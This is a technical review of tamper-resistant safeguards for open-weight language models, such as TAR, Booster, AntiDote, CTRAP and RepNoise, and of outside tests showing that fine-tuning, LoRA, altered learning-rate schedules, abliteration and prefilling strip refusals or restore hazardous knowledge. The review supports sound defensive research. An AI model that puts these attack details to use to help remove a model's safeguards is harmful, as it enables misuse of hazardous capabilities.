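The final tests used five attacks, each with ten passes (about 170 steps at the usual batch size) over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. After these attacks, the attack success rate averaged 63.9% with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. Before any attack, the rate was 31.4% with TAR and 14.7% for the original. TAR therefore made the model less safe as released and only slightly safer after an attack. TAR's developers say they prioritized safety after attack, and suggest combining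 TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

The training seemed to succeed, since by the end the attacked copy favoured the refusal almost every time throughout the simulated attack. But the protection didn't carry over well to longer attacks with different data. The loss may also be too easy to satisfy, because a model can rank a refusal above one particular harmful answer and still write a different harmful one.

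### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper, released in August 2024, claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. The later version changed this to hundreds. The first version tested attacks of mostly 1,000 steps, with some of 5,000, and reported an average biology score of 31.3% after attack. The later version ran each 500-step attack three times and reported a higher average, 35.2%, even though the attacks were shorter.

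The change followed an outside test. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's data. TAR's developers traced this to a fault in the data-shuffling software, which ignored the random seeds they had set and used a default. As a result, their test attacks presented data in orders already used in training.

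After fixing the fault, they ran the same 1,000-step attack five times with the data in different orders. The attacker made little progress for about 500 steps in every run, but after that the results varied. Whether the safeguard lasted for 1,000 steps could therefore depend only on the order of the data, and an attacker can easily try several orders.

They also found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a significant amount of hazardous material. The retain loss had trained the model to keep some of what the safeguard was meant to remove, which left a weakness that users could exploit with prompts alone. The weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and trained new models.

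The revised claim is still notable, because 500 steps is almost eight times the length of the simulated attacks. But the safeguard is much weaker than the original claim suggested.

### Booster: one simulated step

Later designs mostly try to make the simulated attacker cheaper. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, reduce the attack to a single step of fixed length. They minimise

L_safe(θ) + λ [ L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − α g/‖g‖) ]

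L_safe is the usual loss on safe answers, L_harm is the loss on harmful answers, and g is the gradient of L_harm. The bracket measures how much one step of harmful training lowers L_harm. PRO later used the same term for watermarks, with the same step length (0.1) and weight (5).

Huang and colleagues first tried raising the harmful loss after the simulated step, much as MLAC does, but training became unstable and the model tended to repeat a single word. The bracketed term avoids this because raising both of its losses equally gains nothing. Booster aims to make the harmful loss fall slowly during an attack, wherever it begins. After safety training, the loss on harmful answers was lower with Booster (1.74) than without it (3.92), so the attacker doesn't start from a high loss.

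Their attacker is also weaker than one who has downloaded the weights, because the attacker is a customer of a company that fine-tunes models. The customer supplies the data, but the company chooses the training method and learning rate. In the main tests, 10% of the customer's data was harmful, and the company trained on the full dataset for 20 passes using LoRA. The table shows Llama-2-7B's harmful score, the share of its answers to 1,000 harmful requests that a moderation model judges unsafe.

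| Customer's examples | Training steps | Ordinary safety training | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 50.9 |

Booster helped in every row, but it delayed the damage more than it prevented it. Mixing the harmful examples with more harmless ones did not help the defence. The score rose from 25.5% with 200 harmful examples among 1,000 to 33.6% with 200 among 2,000, probably because the larger dataset also meant twice as many training steps.

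The method needs little harmful data. Fifty examples were enough to simulate the attack, although twenty were not. But it is sensitive to the length of the simulated step. Increasing the length from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the harmful score from 8.3% to 72.4%, well above the 31.8% without simulation. Huang and colleagues also note that the best settings vary with the customer's task, which the company doesn't know when it trains the safeguard.

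### AntiDote: an attacker that learns

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, replace the simulated training run with a second neural network. This network reads the model's activations as it processes a harmful request and produces a LoRA patch designed to make the model comply. Training alternates between two phases:

- The developer freezes the model and trains the attacking network to produce patches that make the model prefer harmful answers.
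- The developer freezes the attacking network and trains the model to prefer safe answers with the patch applied. A separate loss, calculated without the patch, preserves its other abilities.

The attacking network adapts as the defence improves, whereas TAR's developers chose their attack recipes in advance. Producing a patch also takes much less computation than fine-tuning a model. Sanyal and colleagues add that the developer can differentiate through this network instead of using the first-order approximation. This removes the approximation's error from the gradient, but the network is only a stand-in for fine-tuning. It writes a new patch for each request, while a real attacker makes one set of changes that has to work for all requests, and can build it up over thousands of steps.

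Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on data that was 20% harmful. The harmful score averaged 38.6% with ordinary safety training, 29.0% with TAR, 9.6% with Booster and 7.4% with AntiDote. AntiDote's lead over Booster is small, and Booster did slightly better on Aya Expanse 8B (9.6% against 9.8%) and clearly better when the harmless data consisted of school mathematics problems (6.5% against 8.8%).

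AntiDote also reports broad resistance to 52 attacks. Some of these, such as role-playing prompts, leave the weights unchanged, so the result only partly measures whether the safeguard survives changes to the weights.

### CTRAP: making the attack break the model

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CTRAP* that removing harmful knowledge can't work for long while the model remains good at learning. They took two Llama-2-7B models protected by defences that remove knowledge without simulating an attack, and fine-tuned them on 500 harmful examples. Both models resisted at first, but within about 400 steps their losses on harmful answers were close to those of an undefended model.

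CTRAP therefore tries to make harmful training destroy the ability to learn and write. Like Booster, it simulates one step, but without fixing the step's length, and it applies a different loss afterwards:

L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − αg)

L_align covers safe and helpful answers. L_collapse is low when the model predicts the same fixed token, such as "error", whatever the conversation. For a small step,

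L_collapse(θ − αg) ≈ L_collapse(θ) − α ⟨∇L_collapse(θ), g⟩

The last term favors weights from which moving in the direction that teaches harmful answers also makes the model collapse. If L_collapse(θ) itself became small, the model would be broken before release, so L_align has to prevent that.

Each harmful training step is meant to push the model further towards collapse, while harmless training is meant to move it in other directions and leave it intact. This depends on the real attack resembling the simulated one. Attackers also have a reason to mix ordinary conversation into their data, because training on fluent replies works against the collapse.

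Yi and colleagues report that their method protects three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters better than earlier defences, including Booster, while preserving performance on harmless tasks. Their evidence for how it works is less clear. They say the collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning and treat this as a sign that the trap has worked, but by their own definition the loss should fall as the model collapses.

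### What the safeguards cost

TAR has the clearest drawback. Across the three hazardous subjects, it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The version that protects refusals lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation graded by another language model, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A developer would release a noticeably worse model to everyone to slow down a few attackers.

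Honest users can still teach a TAR model something new. After two passes over economics texts, the biology version's accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, this test used a learning rate one-tenth of the lower of the two in TAR's simulated biology attacks, so it doesn't show how the safeguard would affect more intensive fine-tuning.

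Booster appears to have much smaller drawbacks. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, because each update needs three gradients instead of one, but later fine-tuning took no longer than usual. Before any customer fine-tuning, Gemma-2-9B solved 13.4% of school mathematics problems with Booster and 13.8% with ordinary safety training. Both scores are very low for this model, which reached about 59% after fine-tuning on such problems with either method, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy Booster would take away from a model that was still good at mathematics.

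Sanyal and colleagues report that AntiDote reduces performance by less than 0.5%, and in most of their comparisons accuracy is slightly higher than with ordinary safety training. They measure performance after fine-tuning the model on the tested task, which can restore abilities that the safeguard damaged. By the same measure, TAR's average accuracy across four benchmarks was 0.9 points lower than with ordinary safety training, although TAR's developers found a loss of more than ten points in the model as released.

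## Do these safeguards hold when others test them?

The researchers who designed each safeguard also chose the attacks in its original tests. Someone who knows a defence well can easily and unintentionally pick attacks that it happens to handle. Outside testers have since repeated some of the original tests, searched for stronger attacks, and run attacks for longer. Most of the safeguards gave little protection under these tests, including several that developers had trained against simulated fine-tuning.

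### Running the same attack again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* re-examines TAR and another defence, RepNoise, because their developers had stated clearly what each should withstand and what would count as failure. The tests are limited to fine-tuning, the only kind of attack that either group had claimed its defence could resist.

RepNoise doesn't simulate an attack, so it provides a useful comparison with TAR. Its developers train the model to minimise

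L_retain − a L_harm + b KL( p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

L_retain is the ordinary loss on harmless text. The second term raises the model's loss on harmful answers. The third pushes z, the model's activations on harmful text x, towards random Gaussian noise. The constants a and b are weights. RepNoise's developers applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defence.

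The original tests always presented the attacker's data in the same order, so the evaluators first shuffled it, changing nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates that RepNoise's developers had used, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended model. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, so they were accurate but showed only one of several possible outcomes.

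TAR also proved weaker when others repeated its tests. Its developers had reported that two 1,000-step attacks recovered no hazardous biology knowledge, and that a third raised accuracy to only about 45%. Guessing scores 25%, and the original model scores about 70%. In the repeated tests, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for each of the three attacks.

One run is not enough to show that a defence holds. Suppose an attack works one time in five. A researcher who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence hold. An attacker needs only one success, and five tries give a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one.

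Next, the evaluators replaced each group's fine-tuning code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. RepNoise then gave no visible protection, and the attacks on TAR became more consistent. A flaw in the original RepNoise attack may explain part of the difference. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the attack's loss covered the questions and the blank padding after each answer, so some of the training taught the model nothing about harmful answers. The test was also flawed because 75.3% of its questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. With separate questions, the evaluators found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

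The evaluators also made a small change to the learning-rate schedule of one of the attacks on TAR. The original attack sometimes failed, but the altered one recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time, with almost exactly the same amount of compute. They also confirmed that LoRA fine-tuning largely breaks TAR, as TAR's developers had found.

The attacks that tended to fail against TAR had extremely large gradients in the first few steps and a sudden jump in the attacker's loss. The evaluators suspect that these oversized updates damaged the model, and that TAR works partly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable. This would explain TAR's sensitivity to the schedule, since an attack with a steadier start would avoid the damage.

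If they are right, this is a weakness in the objective itself and could affect other methods that simulate attacks. Training rewards any change that keeps hazardous knowledge low after the simulated attack. The model can either lose the knowledge or make the simulated attacker's particular training recipe fail. Both are rewarded, so the safeguard may not hold against an attacker who uses a different recipe.

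### What a rating would have to state

The evaluators compare durable safeguards to burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. Buyers can use the tools and time tested to decide whether the safe is secure enough for them.

A similar rating for a model would name the permitted kinds of fine-tuning, the range of settings, the amount of data and the number of steps. It would also report the worst result in that range, rather than the average that TAR's developers emphasised. The developers could exclude LoRA from their claim, but LoRA is one of the most popular ways to fine-tune a model, so the rating would then be of little use to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

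The comparison is also limited because a burglar has to work on the premises, where 15 minutes can be long enough for the police to arrive. Someone who has downloaded a model can work undisturbed and start again from a fresh copy whenever an attempt fails, so the rating should include the number of attempts as well as the number of steps.

### Knowledge that a low score can hide

The developer of a safeguard against hazardous knowledge needs to know whether the model has lost the information or merely fails the test. The first public release of TAR's biology model scored 24.0% when the evaluators used the standard exam format, which suggested that the model had lost the information. Adding the marker that normally opens a text raised the score to 39.8%. When the evaluators used Llama's usual chat format and extracted the answers from the model's full replies, it scored above 45%. The second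 release, which TAR's developers trained on cleaner data, scored between 24% and 28% across four prompt formats.

Even the second release may have kept more hazardous knowledge than its score suggests. Fine-tuning it only on text that the safeguard was not meant to affect restored most of its accuracy on hazardous biology. The evaluators argue that training on unrelated text can't bring back information a model has lost. This assumes the text was unrelated, which is open to some doubt because the data that TAR's developers used to preserve the first release's other abilities contained many biology-related texts.

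The evidence on RepNoise is clearer. Fine-tuning a RepNoise-trained model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions. Earlier researchers had chosen these examples because they tend to weaken safety training, so a typical user's data would probably do less damage. But the examples contained no harmful answers, so the model must have retained the ability to write such answers.

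The evaluators also ran a wider set of tests on both releases of TAR's biology model than its developers had. The table shows the results as percentages, and in the last two rows a higher figure means a less safe model.

| Test | Original Llama 3 | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
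| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The loss on MMLU is close to what TAR's developers reported, but MMLU is a multiple-choice exam where each answer is a single letter. When the TAR model had to write out its reasoning or a program, it often produced nonsense, as it did when asked basic biology questions such as what microbiology is. Its answers to such questions had a perplexity of 16.4, compared with 3.8 for the original model.

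The last two rows may worry a developer more. Training the model to withhold hazardous biology information made it more willing to answer other harmful requests, possibly because the training overwrote some of its earlier refusals.

These results cover only two defences, on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the evaluators did not test the version of TAR that protects refusals. The results are strong evidence against the original claims for TAR and RepNoise, but they don't show that every defence of this kind fails.

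### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench* tests many more models, 21 in all, and uses an automatic search to choose the attack settings. The models are open-weight, have up to 8 billion parameters, and come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR. Each model is tested against nine kinds of attack: six forms of deliberately harmful fine-tuning, two of harmless fine-tuning, and one that leaves the weights unchanged.

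For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, the search ran 40 trials with different learning rates, numbers of steps and other settings, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. The researchers then chose the most harmful model whose score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge and reasoning exam, had fallen by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because an attack can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the exam, down from 59%.

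They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores each reply from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and those of the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Size did not seem to help, since in a smaller search with one kind of attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

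TAR did better than the other four defended models but had a major drawback. The table compares it with the undefended model and CRL, a defence that separates the model's internal activations for harmful and harmless requests.

| | Undefended | CRL | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Harmful requests refused, average over harmful fine-tuning | 10% | about 10% | 38% |
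| Average harmfulness after harmful fine-tuning, scored by a second grader | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro before any attack | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.18 |

TAR's lower harmfulness scores are hard to interpret because StrongREJECT scores vague or unconvincing answers lower, and a model that has lost much of its general ability will write more of them. The refusal rate is better evidence that some of the safeguard survived. But an attacker can use whichever attack works best, and under that attack TAR reduced the harmfulness score by only 0.12.

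The limit on lost ability may also have made TAR look better than it was. A tenth of 0.18 is 0.018, or about ten of the 560 exam questions. Chance could easily produce a difference that large, so the rule may have excluded some successful attacks on TAR. But the test was probably unfair to TAR too, because it seems to have used the biology version, which was designed to withhold hazardous biology and not to refuse harmful requests in general. TamperBench compares the model's lost ability with the figures that TAR's developers reported for that version, which suggests it was the one tested.

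To test a wider range of defences, the researchers wrote their own implementations of seven and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 on average after harmful fine-tuning. Their version of TAR lowered this to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune, scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were within 0.04 of the undefended scores.

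The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the attacked models still had average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. Some of this may be due to the implementation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data as CTRL damaged the model just as badly, so the settings or data, rather than the defence itself, could have caused the damage. The researchers used the default settings from each original paper, which may not suit other models.

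They therefore gave Booster and TAR a fairer chance by searching for the best defence settings too. Against the full LoRA attack, this made little difference, and harmfulness remained at 0.82 or above in every case. Against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, the tuned defences did better:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the weak attack, undefended | Harmfulness after the weak attack, tuned defence |
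|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The researchers chose the defence settings using this same weak attack, so the table shows roughly the best these methods can do. Even so, it suggests that training against simulated attacks does provide some protection, but that this protection disappears when the attacker has more steps and more harmful data.

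### Letting the attack continue

A stronger attack can differ from a weaker one in several ways at once. Zloczower and colleagues isolated the effect of duration by running the same attack for longer. They applied each of six defences to four models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β). They then fine-tuned each defended model, and an undefended copy, on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or complete passes through the data. They repeated this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

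Two of the six defences, Booster and CTRAP, simulate a step of harmful fine-tuning during training. The other four are Vaccine, SDD, VAA and an unlearning method called SAM-unlearning. TAR, which trains against longer simulated attacks, was not among the six, so these results are not direct evidence about that approach.

Zloczower and colleagues saved the model at 21 points in each run and measured harmfulness with a StrongREJECT grader on 1,000 new requests. They measured capability as average accuracy across four multiple-choice tests. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520.

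Every run ended higher, but a defence could allow a small increase and still be useful, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so using any of these defences made almost no difference.

The delay was also often short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch (1,125 steps), over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so an attacker would rarely have needed all three epochs.

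Capability varied much more between defences. The table shows four cases at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241, after a peak of 0.363 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | no higher than 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

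The attack on Llama-2 defended with Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable than it had been before. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training wreck the model, but the capability of Zephyr defended with CTRAP fell by only 0.073, while its harmfulness rose almost to the level of the undefended Llama-3.1.

### The model that stayed safe

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. VAA first fine-tunes a model on harmful data to identify which safety examples it forgets and which it retains. It then perturbs the weights during safety training and puts more emphasis on whichever group the model currently handles worse. This is meant to keep the most easily forgotten refusals from disappearing first.

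The defended Zephyr was a much weaker model, though. It scored 0.425 on capability at release, compared with 0.664 for the original, and fell to 0.378 in the attack at the highest learning rate. Most of the test questions have four options, so guessing would score roughly 0.25. VAA had therefore removed more than half of the original model's lead over guessing before any attack. Because the grader scores replies by how useful they would be for the harmful request, some of the apparent safety could be a lack of ability, and the published averages don't show how much.

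VAA also did not work equally well on other models. On Qwen3, harmfulness rose substantially before falling again, and capability ended close to guessing. The defence succeeded in a sense, because an attacker would have little use for such a model, but the released model had already been fairly weak. Zloczower and colleagues can't say whether VAA would keep Zephyr safe beyond three epochs.

Their experiment has other limits. They ran each combination of defence, model and learning rate only once, with one random seed, although *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* had shown how much results can vary between seeds. Chance could therefore explain the Zephyr exception or small differences between defences, but it is unlikely to explain increases in all 72 runs. All the attacks used the same dataset. Zloczower and colleagues also had to adapt SAM-unlearning from removing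 biology knowledge to protecting refusals, so its results may not reflect the original method.

### Is delay worth having?

Supporters of these defences can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to last forever, because some attackers will give up if an attack takes longer or costs more. They can add that later methods may last longer. The researchers who tested TAR and RepNoise partly agree, saying that the defences may raise attackers' costs in some cases and that future versions could improve.

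Casper and colleagues reviewed the outside tests and found that ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, while the best defences last for several hundred. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Some of the difference may arise because the review counts steps and these papers count examples. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps use 19,200 examples, so a developer can truthfully report resistance to thousands of examples for a defence that fails after a few hundred steps.

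Going from dozens of steps to several hundred makes an attack roughly ten times longer, but the shorter attack takes very little time or money. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Computing figures in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* put a typical 1,000-step attack on TAR at about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. One of the GPUs the evaluators used could plausibly perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the attack would take it about 40 minutes, and 40 attempts would take about a day.

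Suitable training data might be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for such data could be a serious obstacle. It is unlikely to be one for removing refusals, since Zloczower and colleagues ran all their attacks with public data. It could be one for restoring specialised hazardous knowledge, because good data is harder to find. But if a safeguard only hides that knowledge, the attacker doesn't need to find it elsewhere. Models protected with TAR recovered the knowledge after training on supposedly unrelated text, which suggests that TAR may only hide it.

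Delaying attackers is also less valuable for open-weight models, because once one person removes the safeguards, they can share the modified model. Any loss of general ability from the defence affects everyone who uses the official release. A loss as large as TAR's would be hard to justify if it only delayed an attacker by a few hours.

A few hundred steps of resistance could be much more useful where the developer keeps control of the training. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can limit the number of steps, screen the data, and withdraw a customer's model if the safeguard fails. Huang and colleagues designed Booster for that setting. The weak attack in *TamperBench* is closer to that setting than to an attack on downloaded weights, and Booster did well against it on one of the two models in the table.

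Safeguards that only delay attackers might still protect honest users from removing them by accident, because these users don't keep trying different attacks until one works. The evidence for this is thin. After harmless fine-tuning, CRL had an average harmfulness score of 0.26 in TamperBench, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but CRL doesn't simulate fine-tuning. To claim this benefit for a method such as TAR, a developer would need to test it on the kinds of fine-tuning that ordinary users do.

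The hope that methods will improve is reasonable but unproven. PATCHER's results suggest that longer simulated attacks can help, but outside testers have not yet run comparable tests on it. Casper and colleagues point out that existing defences each train against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against a more varied set might give protection that generalises better. They also say that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply by training a finished model.

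## Does protection against one kind of change carry over to another?

The case for training against a wider set of attacks would be much stronger if protection extended to changes the developer never simulated. Researchers can test this directly by training a model against one kind of change and then applying another. Few have set out to do so, but several published experiments do it incidentally. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) comes closest to a full test. It compares safeguards trained against fine-tuning, against abliteration, and against both. Abliteration is a direct edit to the weights that suppresses a model's refusals without further training.

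| Trained against | Tested on | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear merging (MAT watermark) | Fine-tuning on German, mathematics or French | Detection 2.7 points higher on average than with ordinary distillation | Scharff and colleagues |
| Linear merging (MergePrint fingerprint) | Pruning half the weights | Worked every time, compared with 83% for an older fingerprint | Yamabe and colleagues |
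| Full fine-tuning (TAR safeguard) | LoRA fine-tuning | Failed against both attacks | *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* |
| Full fine-tuning (TAR safeguard) | Abliteration | Attack success rate of 83%, compared with 99% without a defence | Kuo and colleagues |
| Abliteration (ART safeguard) | Fine-tuning | Attack success rate of 77% with or without the defence | Kuo and colleagues |

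### From merging to fine-tuning

Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned their watermarked models into experts before merging them, so their results also show how well the watermark survives fine-tuning alone. Before fine-tuning, the detector caught about 98% of texts. After fine-tuning, it caught on average about 15% to 25% of the German and mathematics experts' texts in their own subjects and 28% to 40% of their other texts. The German and French fine-tuning each ran for roughly 1,800 steps, which an ordinary user could easily do.

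Merge training made little difference to these losses. The table shows TPR@1%FPR for each expert before any merging:

| Fine-tuned on | English, ordinary | English, MAT | German, ordinary | German, MAT | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 35.4 | 33.8 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 25.0 | 28.5 |
| Mathematics | 34.9 | 36.1 | 41.4 | 39.8 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| French | 52.0 | 51.4 | 42.2 | 53.8 | 21.0 | 27.0 |

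MAT's average advantage was 2.7 points, compared with 30 points in linear merges of the German and mathematics experts. Nearly half of the 2.7 points came from one result, German text from the French expert. MAT was 3 to 6 points ahead on mathematics text after all three kinds of fine-tuning, but it still missed more than 70% of those texts. It made no difference on English text. These figures are the best available test of the abstract's suggestion that adversarial training works against post-training modifications in general, and they give it very little support.

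The result may be due to how MAT simulates merges. Every simulated merge lies on the straight line between the original weights and the watermarked ones, so it only weakens the watermark. Fine-tuning uses text without a watermark and changes the weights in directions that the simulation didn't include.

Yamabe and colleagues conclude that their fingerprint's resistance generalises beyond merging, and their results seem to support this. They trained the fingerprint only against simulated merging, but it also survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, 8-bit quantization, and pruning of up to half the weights. It disappeared when they pruned 60%.

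The quantization and pruning results are weak evidence that protection against merging carries over to other changes, because the older instructional fingerprint did almost as well. It survived quantization and the pruning of up to 40% of the weights without loss, and it too disappeared at 60%. The two fingerprints differed clearly only under fine-tuning, and they use different prompts as well as different training. Yamabe and colleagues did not fine-tune a version of MergePrint trained without the simulated merge, which would have isolated the merge's effect.

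A simple explanation is that training at a one-tenth share made the MergePrint fingerprint stronger than it needed to be, which helps it withstand other kinds of damage. A text watermark can't have as much excess strength, which would explain why MAT's protection did not extend to fine-tuning in the same way.

Protection may also carry over when two changes damage the weights in similar ways. When Wang and colleagues used a pruned model to search for SRAF's fingerprint queries, the queries also held up better after DARE and DELLA merges, which discard some of the differences between models before combining them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pruned model led the search to favor queries that depend on the largest weights, which tend to survive both pruning and this kind of merging. Training against linear merges also helps with SLERP and TIES, although SLERP resembles linear merging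 much more closely than TIES does.

### From one kind of fine-tuning to another

TAR's developers trained its biology safeguard against six simulated fine-tuning attacks. All six updated every weight, used the same optimiser and batch size, and ran at one of two learning rates. The safeguard often survived attacks several times longer than these, but its resistance varied against LoRA and some learning rates not used in the simulations. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* attributes this variation to the choice of simulated attacks.

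TAR fails against LoRA even though full fine-tuning can make any change to the weights that LoRA can. A safeguard that withstood every possible full fine-tuning run would also withstand LoRA, but TAR trains only against the paths that one optimiser takes through the weights, and a LoRA run takes a different path. The outside evaluators suspect that TAR works partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. That would fit this result, because a method with smaller or steadier early updates could avoid the instability.

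TAR's developers argue that they could fix such weaknesses by adding the successful attack to training. They had done this once, with an attack that mixed harmless text and hazardous biology, and it also helped against other attacks. Across the 24 other attacks, which exclude both versions of the one added to training, average accuracy fell from about 43.8% to 35.7%.

The patch may have protected the model against a rearranged attack as well as a longer one. The simulated version of the attack used harmless text first and hazardous text second, while the test version reversed the order, if the paper's appendix describes it correctly. But 22 of the other 24 attacks also used full fine-tuning, mostly on the same hazardous text. The final model, which includes the patch, still failed against LoRA. TAR's developers suggest that future work could easily fix this too, but they did not try adding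 LoRA to the simulated attacks.

Honest users fine-tune on far more datasets than a developer could rehearse, so it would help if one dataset could stand in for many. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, tested this on models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Their method, ILU, avoids the cost of simulating fine-tuning and instead minimises

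L_unlearn(θ) + λ [ dL_ft(w · f_θ) / dw, at w = 1 ]²

L_unlearn is the ordinary loss for removing the knowledge, L_ft is the loss on a fine-tuning dataset, f_θ is the model's output, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The second term is small when scaling the output up or down would not improve the model's performance on the dataset. ILU uses this as a sign that the model is already close to a stable point for that task.

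The general form of ILU adds one such penalty for each of several datasets, but a single dataset unrelated to the hazardous subject was enough to make the model more resilient to fine-tuning on tasks that the training had not included. Across six tasks, including mathematics, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis, ILU improved resilience by an average of 23% over RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text. This is encouraging for cases where fine-tuning removes the protection by accident, but an attacker would train on the hazardous subject itself.

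*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a benchmark of methods for removing knowledge, found that a model's resistance to relearning the removed subject can differ markedly from its resistance to fine-tuning on other subjects. Adding TAR or an ILU-style penalty typically improved resilience across the benchmark's measures.

### From fine-tuning to changes without training

Kuo and colleagues tested whether safeguards against fine-tuning also hold against attackers who do no training. They used abliteration and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and the model continues it. Anyone who downloads a model can use prefilling, though it is not a post-training modification because it leaves the weights unchanged.

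Their headline result is that these attacks raised success rates on safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Most of the increase came from abliteration. The table shows its effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the edit:

| Test set | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
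| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

TAR seems to have given a fair amount of protection against the edit, even though Kuo and colleagues simulated only 4 to 16 steps of fine-tuning instead of the original 64. SEAM, which gave little protection, doesn't simulate fine-tuning and instead makes harmful and ordinary training conflict. The figure "below 10%" does not fit TAR on HarmBench, where 29% of requests succeeded before any attack.

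However, TAR's apparent advantage is uncertain. Its general-knowledge score was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the model without an added safeguard, so some of its failures to answer may be due to lost ability. The paper also gives two different figures for TAR on HarmBench, 33% and 77%, after what it describes as the same search. In another experiment, with a different judge and different BeaverTails questions, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, compared with 26% earlier.

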